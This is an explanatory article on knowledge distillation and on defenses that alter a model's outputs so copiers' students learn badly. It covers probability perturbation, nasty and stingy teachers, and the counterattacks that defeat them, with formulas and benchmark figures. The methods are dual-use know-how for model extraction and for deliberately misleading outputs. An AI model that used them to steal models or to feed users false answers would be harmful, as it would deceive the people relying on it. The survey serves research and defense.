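# Altering a model's outputs so that students trained on them learn badly

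## What is distillation, and which outputs can a provider alter to hinder it?

Distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to shrink their own models, because a very large network is accurate but expensive to run, and a small student can reproduce much of its behavior at a fraction of the cost. But anyone who can send a model questions and store the replies can train a student on them, even without the consent of the teacher's owner. Companies that sell access to their models give every customer this opportunity, and a copier, meaning someone who trains a student without the provider's permission, can look like any other customer. Researchers have therefore tried to alter the replies so that they still serve the people who read them but make poor training data.

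Distillation became an issue in trade politics in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), and advised American providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation is a common practice and a neutral technique that American firms also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic and the agencies also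 call the technique legitimate, but object to its use without permission.

### Logits, temperature and soft labels

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, begins by computing one raw score for each class. These scores are its logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, used a softmax with one extra setting, the temperature *T*:

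$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i* and $q_i$ its probability. At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities.

Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a BMW and has three classes to choose from, with logits of 5, 2 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
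| BMW | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

(Rounding makes the third column add up to 1.01.) The hard label is the word "BMW". The soft label is the whole column of probabilities, which also ranks the wrong classes, so a student can learn that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than it resembles a carrot. The three classes come from Hinton and colleagues, who argued that the relative probabilities of wrong answers reveal a lot about how a model generalizes. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse.

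Raising the temperature changes how much each class counts in training but adds no information, since the ranking is the same in both columns. A class with a probability of 0.16 affects the student noticeably, while one with 0.01 barely does. A copier can also soften the probabilities itself, because the logarithm of each ordinary probability equals the logit plus a constant that is the same for every class, and the softmax cancels that constant. A provider that returns precise probabilities has therefore in effect returned the logits too.

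Training pushes the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The classic loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + w\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is low when *b* gives high probability to the classes that *a* favors. The first term compares the teacher's soft label $p^{(T)}$ with the student's probabilities $q^{(T)}$ at the same raised temperature. The second compares the student's probabilities at temperature 1 with the correct label *y*, if it is known. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the weight *w* on the correct label was considerably lower than the weight on the soft label. The gradients from the soft labels shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps changes in temperature from upsetting the balance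 between the terms. For a fixed teacher, minimizing the first cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The effect can be large. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the smaller network to match the big one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that digit, though they tuned the correction on the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A customer who wants to know which digit is in a picture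 never looks at those probabilities, so they are an obvious thing for a provider to alter.

### Distilling a language model

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. A copier with access to all those probabilities could train a student to match them at each position. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a study of machine translation, tested this word-level method and a simpler one, in which the teacher generates whole sentences and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary data.

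The plainer method is the one that matters for commercial models, because it needs only text. Token probabilities were once widely available from providers, but many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* The copier collects prompts $q_1, \dots, q_n$, stores the teacher's responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and trains the student to predict each response token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning, and Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write its loss as

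$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

where $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the *t*-th token of a response, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. It is the same cross-entropy as before with a hard label at each position, namely the token that the teacher happened to draw.

Hiding the teacher's soft labels (the probabilities it gives each token) makes copying slower and noisier, but a copier with enough sampled text can still approximate them. If the teacher samples from its ordinary distribution and gives a token a probability of 27%, that token appears in about 27 of every 100 draws. Averaged over enough samples, the student's loss on the text approaches the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution.

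### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a school problem that asks how many seats stay empty on an airplane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three quarters of the seats in each row. The answer is 24, but a student could reach that number by many bad rules, such as always doubling the number of rows. A trace shows that 12 × 8 = 96, that three quarters of 96 is 72, and that 96 − 72 = 24. Each token of the trace is a separate target in the loss, and the student predicts later steps with the earlier ones as input.

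Theory supports this intuition. *CoT Information* (2025) notes that for functions complex enough to represent multi-step reasoning, learning from inputs and outputs alone can be statistically intractable, meaning that no realistic number of examples is enough. Ma and colleagues measured the difference by training three small open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They trained each model once on a teacher's full traces and once on final answers only. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved after each kind of training. The number at the end of a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

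| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

On GSM8K, the traces account for nearly all of the student's gain. Results are more mixed on MATH, where the smallest Llama gains under two points from traces, presumably because the problems are too hard for it either way. Part of the GSM8K gap may also arise because a student trained on bare answers learns to skip the working that the arithmetic needs. The value of a trace therefore depends on the student and the task. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which constructs traces to suit a given student, allows for this by including an empty trace among its options. When the student can follow the steps, though, the trace is most of what a copier wants,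 and defenses for language models focus on it.

### Two requirements that pull against each other

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, ask two things of a defense. Students trained on the altered outputs should do worse on a chosen task than students trained on the unaltered ones, which they call non-distillability. And the altered outputs should remain probable under the teacher's ordinary distribution, which they call nominal utility. Ma and colleagues state a similar pair in terms of accuracy:

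$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{R}) > \delta, \qquad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_{R}) \le \epsilon$$

$S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the original responses, and $S_R$ is a student trained on the altered ones. *T* is the unaltered teacher, and $T_R$ is the altered version that customers use. The defender wants a large δ and a small ε.

Either condition is easy to meet by itself. Replying with random words would teach a student nothing but would drive away customers, while changing nothing would serve customers and copiers equally well. Meeting both is hard because, as Allouah and colleagues explain, the outputs that make a model more useful also make it easier to imitate. For example, a student learns from the same steps that let a customer check an answer. Defenders can exploit the fact that a training loss depends on every probability and every token, while a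 person looks at the top class or reads a trace for its meaning.

Both conditions are imprecise. "Worse" in the first inequality means worse than a student trained on clean outputs. A student can score well below that level and still beat its undistilled baseline, the score it would have had without any of the teacher's outputs, so the copier still gains. Savani and colleagues state a stricter aim at one point, that training on the altered tokens should not improve the student on the task at all. "Useful" can also mean different things. A reply with garbled working and a correct last line passes a test of accuracy but is worthless to someone who wanted to follow the argument. Ma and colleagues therefore add a constraint that the altered trace must keep the meaning and quality of the original, which rules out random tokens and nonsense phrases. Allouah and colleagues score traces on whether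 a reader could identify and check each step.

### Where a provider can intervene

The provider controls only its own side of the exchange. It cannot choose the copier's prompts, the student or the training method. That leaves four places to act:

- It can change the returned probabilities after the model has computed them, for instance by distorting the numbers for the wrong classes and leaving the top class where it was.
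- It can retrain the teacher, so that the weights themselves produce outputs that are hard to learn from. This adds no step at the time of the query, but the provider cannot adjust the strength of the defense without training again.
- It can interfere with the choice of each token, shifting the model's next-token probabilities before every draw, as antidistillation sampling does.
- It can let the teacher write normally and then rewrite the finished text, usually with a second language model, before the customer sees it.

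Because the provider does not know which student a copier will train, many of these defenses use a proxy student, a stand-in model that typically needs much less compute than the teacher. The designer tunes the alteration until it harms the proxy, and must then test whether it also harms other models.

Libon and colleagues call this family of methods output perturbation. It differs from withholding outputs, where the provider returns less information, such as a class name without its probabilities or an answer without its reasoning trace. Withholding deprives customers of the same information as copiers. Rate limits and account monitoring restrict how many replies a copier can gather but don't change the replies. Watermarks and fingerprints help a provider show afterward that someone copied the model, but they don't make the student less capable.

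Replacing a reasoning trace with a summary is on the border between withholding an output and altering it, because the provider hides the original and shows new text in its place. Libon and colleagues count it as output perturbation. Summaries alone are weak protection. When Allouah and colleagues trained students on the summaries that commercial models return, without filtering or reweighting the data, the students still picked up a nontrivial share of the capability.

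## How can altered class probabilities mislead a copier while the top answer stays right?

The first defenses of this kind appeared between 2018 and 2022 and protected image classifiers that return a probability for every class. A provider can distort the probabilities below the highest one, which many customers never read. Researchers usually measure the distortion by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the probabilities. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 2, when all the probability has moved to classes that had none.

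### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, passed every probability through a fixed curve. In place of the true probability $y_j$ of class *j*, the provider returns

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big[\,y_j - \beta\Big(s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)\big) - \tfrac12\Big)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $s^{-1}$ is its inverse. β controls the strength of the change, γ controls its shape, and α rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. It can also turn two different probabilities into the same output, so a copier can't simply run it backward. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, true probabilities of 0.001 and 0.24 both become about 0.30 before rescaling.

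On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a student trained on the true probabilities agreed with the teacher on 82% of test images, while one trained on the altered probabilities agreed on 40%. The teacher's own accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, because the curve usually, but not always, keeps the top class.

### Turning the student's gradient

A fixed curve takes no account of how a student learns. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, instead looked for the change that would most disturb the student's next training step. If the provider returns the probabilities $\tilde y$, and the student gives class *i* the probability $q_i$, the student's weights θ move in the direction

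$$a(\tilde y) = -\nabla_\theta H(\tilde y, q) = \sum_i \tilde y_i\, \nabla_\theta \log q_i$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes the student more confident in one class, and the returned probability sets how much that class counts. The provider can therefore steer the step by changing the mix. Its task is to choose the probabilities that turn the step furthest from the honest one:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \angle\big(a(\tilde y),\, a(y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde y_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \tilde y_i = 1,\quad \lVert \tilde y - y\rVert_1 \le \varepsilon$$

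The first two conditions make the answer a valid list of probabilities, and the third limits the L1 distance to ε. The provider can also require that the top class stay the same.

Suppose there are three classes, the teacher's true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and an untrained student gives each class one third. For simplicity, the student's only weights are its three logits. The gradient of the loss is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, or (−0.37, 0.13, 0.23). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

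Now suppose the provider returns (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), an L1 distance of 0.7 from the teacher's original output. The gradient becomes (−0.17, 0.28, −0.12). The student still raises the first logit, but by less, and it also raises the third, which it should have lowered. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, 0.072 / (0.455 × 0.349) ≈ 0.45, so the angle is about 63 degrees. A customer who reads only the top class gets the same answer as before, but one who uses the probabilities, perhaps to send close calls to a human, sees a near tie that was not in the teacher's original output.

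### Maximizing angular deviation

A real student may have millions of weights, and the provider doesn't know them. Orekondy and colleagues computed the gradients on a proxy student instead, and found that one with random, untrained weights worked best. Their method, Maximizing Angular Deviation or MAD, first considers every label that puts all the probability on a single class and picks the one that turns the gradient furthest. It then blends the true probabilities with that label until the L1 distance reaches the limit. The search needs a separate gradient for each class, so it slows down as classes multiply: on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, a prediction took 816 milliseconds instead of 5. (Retraining the teacher once, as with a "nasty teacher", avoids this cost.)

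In tests of MAD on six image datasets, copiers sent 50,000 queries. On MNIST, MAD brought the strongest student below 80% accuracy at an L1 distance of 0.95, while reverse sigmoid and random noise needed about 1.5. These are large changes, but they turned the gradients less than the three-class example suggests. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of about 1, the average turn was 25 degrees, even when the provider could use the student's actual weights. A step that is 25 degrees off still moves about 91% as far in the direction the unaltered answers would give, so MAD at this strength mostly slows the student down. At the maximum distance of 2, the average turn was 115 degrees and the student got worse with training, but answers distorted that much would be of little use to the provider's customers.

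### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a simpler objective. The provider picks a target direction *z* for the student's weights and maximizes the inner product of *z* with the student's step:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle a(\tilde y),\, z\rangle = \max_{\tilde y}\ \sum_i \tilde y_i\, c_i, \qquad c_i = \langle \nabla_\theta \log q_i,\, z\rangle$$

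The score $c_i$ measures how far a step toward class *i* moves the student in the chosen direction. Because the objective is a weighted sum of the returned probabilities, the best answer under the basic conditions moves up to ε/2 of probability from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one. The provider can compute all the scores together, with roughly as much computation as three extra runs of the proxy student. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the method took 0.42 seconds per query, compared with 2.66 for MAD on the same hardware. Antidistillation sampling later used a student's gradients to choose a language model's tokens.

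Mazeika and colleagues also noticed that alterations to different images can cancel out if each one only pushes away from the gradient that the image's unaltered output would produce. They therefore used the same target for every query, a vector *z* of all ones, which pushes all the student's weights upward regardless of the task. They trained the proxy on the copier's own queries, stopping early. This made the defense stronger, but in their tests the provider had the whole batch of queries before it answered any. A company that can't tell copiers from customers would have to approximate that.

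The table gives accuracy in percent for both methods at settings that degrade the teacher only slightly. Students in the MAD tests trained on images unrelated to the teacher's task, while students in the gradient redirection tests trained on images that overlapped with it, so the rows can't be used to rank the two methods.

| Method | Dataset | Teacher, before → after | Student, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
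| MAD | MNIST | 99.4 → over 98.4 | 99.1 → 69.8 |
| MAD | CUB200 | 80.4 → about 78 | 65.1 → 41.9 |
| Gradient redirection | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 → 93.0 | 91.0 → 83.6 |
| Gradient redirection | CIFAR-100 | 75.0 → 74.0 | 64.5 → 56.6 |
| Gradient redirection | CUB200 | 81.4 → 80.4 | 59.7 → 45.9 |

Small alterations barely affected the students. When Mazeika and colleagues used gradient redirection and held the average L1 distance between the original and altered probabilities to 0.1, the three students scored 90.5%, 63.5% and 58.2%, within two points of the undefended scores. At a distance of 0.5, they scored 84.5%, 55.9% and 44.4%.

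In the gradient redirection paper's own test on CIFAR-10, with the teacher losing one point of accuracy, the student reached 83.6% under gradient redirection and 87.4% under MAD. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which tests a rival method of its own, repeated the comparison and found a much smaller gap, 87.3% against 88.7%, where an undefended student reached 91.8%. When the teacher was allowed to lose five points, MAD was much more effective, holding the student to 78.4% against 85.9% under redirection. Both methods hurt the student in both studies, but the claim that redirection is generally better looks weak.

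### Training on the top class alone

A copier can easily counter any defense that preserves the top class by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the class name. In the three-class example, the label becomes (1, 0, 0) whether or not the provider altered the probabilities. For each case, the table shows how far the gradient turns from the one that the unaltered probabilities produce. It also includes a third reply, at the same L1 distance of 0.7, in which the provider lets the top class change.

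| Returned probabilities | Student trains on all of them | Student trains on the top class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), unaltered | 0° | 9° |
| (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), top class kept | 63° | 9° |
| (0.35, 0.2, 0.45), top class changed | 92° | 129° |

When the provider keeps the top class, the copier can cut the damage from 63 degrees to 9 by using only that class. Orekondy and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where students that used only the top class recovered up to their full undefended accuracy against reverse sigmoid and against the version of MAD that keeps the top class. These students still lost 9 points of accuracy against ordinary MAD, which can change the top class.

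But the copier does give something up, because a class name carries less information than a list of probabilities. Lee and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 a student needed 19,200 labels to reach the agreement with the teacher that 4,800 unaltered lists of probabilities gave it. The loss also depends on the task. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, trained students on replies from MAD with the top class kept and the L1 distance held to 1. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

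| Dataset | True probabilities | Altered, used as received | Top class only | Altered, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 63.1 |
| Caltech256 | 83.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 80.2 |
| CUB200 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 60.9 |

The "top class only" column shows the limit of any defense of this type. As long as the top class is intact, a copier can train on it alone, so the provider can lower the copier's accuracy by at most about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CUB200. On Caltech256, a copier that uses only the top class already scores six points higher than one that uses the altered probabilities.

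The last column shows that copiers can often do better still if they know how the defense works, run it on small models of their own, and train a network to turn altered probabilities back into true ones. On Caltech256, this recovers most of the accuracy that MAD had taken away. Tang and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that brought students almost to their undefended level on all four datasets. That attack searched near the true probabilities, which a real copier wouldn't have, so it is better read as a stress test. Their own defense returns one shared list for a whole group of similar predictions, which destroys the details instead of disguising them. Against it, the best student reached 75.2% on Caltech256 and 55.6% on CUB200. This is about the same as the best attack on a service that returns only class names (75.8% and 53.3%), but the defense still gives customers rough probabilities.

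### Giving up the top class

A provider that wants to do more damage has to return some wrong answers. With an L1 limit of ε, it can take ε/2 from the top class and add ε/2 to another, so it can change the top class only when the prediction is uncertain enough that the gap between the two is smaller than ε. Copiers who lack good data tend to send images unlike those the teacher was trained on. The teacher's predictions on these images are less confident, so copiers receive a larger share of the wrong answers than ordinary customers do.

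Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, built a defense on that difference. They trained a second model to give wrong answers and blended its output $\hat f(x)$ with the teacher's true output $f(x)$:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu (y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the teacher's probability for its top class, τ is a threshold, and ν, set to 1,000, makes the switch abrupt. When $y_{\max}$ is above τ, the customer gets essentially the true output. When it is below τ, the reply comes from the misinformation model. *D-ADD (2025)* explains that altering only some replies is appealing because a provider that alters every reply has to keep the alterations mild, or the service stops being useful.

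On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the student reached only 14.3% accuracy under adaptive misinformation, compared with 63.6% under MAD. Both defenses lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. Switching to the top class doesn't help this copier, because the defense has often changed the top class. In the tests by Tang and colleagues on CUB200, where the teacher lost only one point of accuracy, a student that used the altered probabilities scored 52.1% and one that used only the top class scored 27.3%. Using the repair network also lowered the student's score, to 39.1%.

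The protection is less reliable when the copier's images resemble the customers'. With overlapping images and a one-point drop in the teacher's accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues found that adaptive misinformation lowered the student's accuracy only from 91.0% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10, but by more than 13 points on CUB200. The reported loss in the teacher's accuracy also understates the harm to some customers, because researchers measure it on ordinary test images. An honest customer who submits an unusual photograph looks like a copier to the detector and gets a deliberately wrong answer.

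## How does a "nasty teacher" network resist distillation, and did the resistance last?

Prediction poisoning calculates a new distortion for every query. A provider can avoid this repeated computation by training the distortion into the network once. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a network, called a nasty teacher. It is an image classifier that is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, but its probabilities make students worse. In the paper's main tests, the copier already has the provider's training images with the correct labels and wants the teacher's probabilities as an extra.

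### Training the distortion into the network

The provider trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns to classify in the usual way, and the provider then freezes its weights. The second is the one that customers will use. It learns from the same images, with the loss

$$L_{\text{nasty}} = H\big(y,\, n^{(1)}\big) \;-\; \omega\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(n^{(T)} \,\|\, p^{(T)}\big)$$

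Here *y* is the correct label, *n* stands for the second network's probabilities, *p* for the first network's, and the number in parentheses is the temperature. The cross-entropy *H* trains the second network to answer correctly. The KL divergence is subtracted, so training makes it larger and drives the second network's softened probabilities away from the first network's. The weight ω sets the strength of the KL term. Ma, Chen and colleagues set it between 0.004 and 0.01, with a temperature of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. A larger ω hurts students more but also lowers the teacher's accuracy more.

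The two terms apply at different temperatures, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table below uses the earlier BMW photograph, with its logits of 5, 2 and 0, and adds invented logits for a nasty teacher.

| Class | Normal logit | Nasty logit | Normal, T = 1 | Nasty, T = 1 | Normal, T = 4 | Nasty, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
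| Carrot | 0 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

At a temperature of 1, the normal network and the nasty teacher both give a confident and correct answer. At a temperature of 4, the nasty teacher's output has a second peak, on the carrot. Real nasty teachers behave similarly. Their softened outputs have several peaks instead of the one a normal network produces, so a single picture might get high scores for both "bird" and "dog".

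A student in these tests is trained with 90% of the weight on matching the teacher's softened probabilities and 10% on the correct label. The small probabilities normally show a student how classes relate, but here they teach it relationships that don't exist, such as a resemblance between BMWs and carrots. Ma, Chen and colleagues call this a false sense of generalization.

### Damage to the students

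The table gives accuracy in percent. In the "No teacher" baseline, the student trains only on the correct labels. ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are compact networks designed for phones, and the ResNets and ResNeXt are larger.

| Dataset | Teacher, normal → nasty | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 95.1 → 94.6 | Small 5-layer network | 86.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
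| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 95.1 → 94.6 | ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, 77.4 → 77.4 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, 77.4 → 77.4 | MobileNetV2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, 77.4 → 77.4 | ResNet-18 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29, 81.9 → 80.3 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 75.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, 58.7 → 57.8 | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7 | 58.1 | 23.2 |
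| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, 58.7 → 57.8 | ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29, 62.8 → 60.2 | ResNeXt-29 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |

Every student did worse with the nasty teacher than with no teacher, including students with the teacher's own architecture. Students larger than the teacher also lost accuracy. According to the paper's introduction, the teacher itself lost less than one point of accuracy, but the ResNeXt teacher lost 2.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

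The student's score of 3.5% isn't a very useful measure of protection, because the copier would notice it, discard the teacher's probabilities and train on the labels, which gives 69.1%. A normal teacher never added more than 4.3 points in these experiments, so a copier with labeled images would lose roughly that much at most by giving up on the teacher.

A nasty teacher does more harm to copiers who have no images. In data-free distillation, the copier trains a second network to generate images that the teacher classifies confidently, and the student learns from the teacher's responses to them. With a ResNet-34 teacher, these students reached 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the teacher was normal and 86.2% when it was nasty. On CIFAR-100, they reached 71.1% and 65.7%. Even at 86.2%, the theft succeeds, because a copier with no data would otherwise have no classifier.

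Ma, Chen and colleagues showed that a network was "undistillable" in the limited sense that students trained with the ordinary distillation loss did no better than the same students trained without distillation. The researchers varied the student's temperature from 1 to 20 and its weight on the soft labels from 0.1 to 1, and the harm persisted, though it was milder at low weights. They did not test a copier who used a different method.

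### Stingy Teacher

In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that a nasty teacher's few false peaks do so much damage, even when the top class is still right, because its outputs are sparse. It concentrates its softened probability on a handful of classes and gives the others almost nothing. If sparsity is enough, the provider doesn't need to retrain anything. Their Stingy Teacher takes the logits of an ordinary network, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to negative infinity, so the softmax gives those classes zero probability.

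The information that remains is accurate. If the provider keeps two classes for the BMW photograph, the student still learns that a BMW resembles a garbage truck. But at a high temperature, such as 20, the label becomes 54% BMW, 46% garbage truck and 0% carrot. This strongly pushes the student to rule out the carrot but gives it hardly any reason to prefer one vehicle to the other. Ma, Huang and colleagues report that this method hurt students even more than the nasty teacher did, both with the original training images and without them.

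The copier chooses the temperature, though, and at a temperature of 1 the same two logits give 95% and 5%, which is an almost ordinary label. Truncated lists do harm students, even when nobody intends them as a defense. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved that storing only a language model's highest probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and found that students trained this way do worse than they could.

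Yilmaz and Keles (2024) combined the two approaches in *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*. They used a normal network to make adversarial images, which are images altered to make a network err. They then trained a new teacher to keep the top class right on clean images while bringing its outputs on them close to a sparse version of its own outputs on the altered images. This pulls the probabilities toward a target, whereas the nasty teacher's loss only pushes them away from those of a normal network.

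### Skeptical students

Kundu, Sun and colleagues published the first reply within the year, *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*. They tested letting the teacher influence only part of the student. They attached an extra classifier partway through a ResNet-18 student, trained it on the teacher's soft labels, and trained the final classifier on the correct labels. The student scored 77.2% on CIFAR-100 when a nasty ResNet-50 taught a classifier after the first of the student's four blocks of layers. That was close to its baseline of 77.6%, and higher than the 72.5% it scored when the same teacher taught the final classifier directly.

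This protects the student by making it ignore the teacher, so on its own it also loses the benefit of a normal teacher. The full "skeptical student" adds a third source of training. The teacher's soft labels apply to a classifier after the second block, the correct labels apply to the network's final output, and that output serves as a soft label for another classifier after the third block. The copier removes the extra classifiers after training.

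Kundu and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 59.5 percentage points over ordinary students of the same nasty teacher. The largest gain was for a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, which rose from 7.1% to 66.6%, still below the 69.2% it reached with no teacher. A ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet exceeded its 63.1% baseline, reaching 65.8%, although some of that gain may come from the student teaching itself.

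The results are similarly ambiguous in the data-free setting, where the student has access only to the teacher's outputs. The skeptical student design raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.0% to 79.9% with a nasty teacher, and from 22.1% to 80.7% with a normal one, so it was mostly fixing a weakness in the data-free method.

In a side experiment, they distilled a nasty ResNet-50 into an ordinary ResNet-18, then used that student to teach a second ResNet-18. The second student reached only 71.0%, about 6.6 points below its baseline, so the false class relationships had passed through the first student, which nobody had trained to be nasty. When they used a skeptical student as the intermediate model instead, the next student scored 79.2%, above the baseline.

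### HTC and SCM

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, left the student's architecture alone and repaired the labels. Their simpler method, High-Temperature Composition or HTC, softens the nasty teacher's outputs at a temperature of around 50 or more, well above the maximum of 20 in the original tests. This shrinks the false peaks and brings out differences among the many low-scoring classes. It also flattens the correct class, so HTC blends the result with the correct label:

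$$y_{\text{HTC}} = (1-a)\, y + a\, n^{(T)}$$

Temperature can't change the order of the classes, so the carrot still outranks the garbage truck. It just matters less.

In an attack called Sequence of Contrastive Models (SCM), the copier uses the nasty loss to train another classifier, with the nasty teacher as the "normal" network. The new classifier learns to be accurate while producing different outputs from the teacher's. The copier can then repeat the process with the new classifier, building a sequence of up to four models. Averaging the models' outputs partly cancels the false peaks, which differ from model to model, and keeps the relationships that all the models share. On CIFAR-100, the KL divergence between a nasty ResNet-18's outputs and the original network's was 14.6. Averaging reduced it to 5.8.

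The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, as Jandial and colleagues measured it.

| Dataset and teacher | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | Skeptical | HTC | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Small network | 86.3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 3.0 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
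| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 23.8 | 54.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 68.63%" is the difference in percentage points between 71.66% and 3.03% in the MobileNetV2 row. Most of it, 65.87 points, only brings the student back to the 68.90% it could reach with no teacher. The copier gains just 2.76 points over that baseline, out of the 3.32 that a normal teacher would have provided. This smaller figure is stronger evidence against the defense, because it means the copier recovered most of what the provider was trying to withhold.

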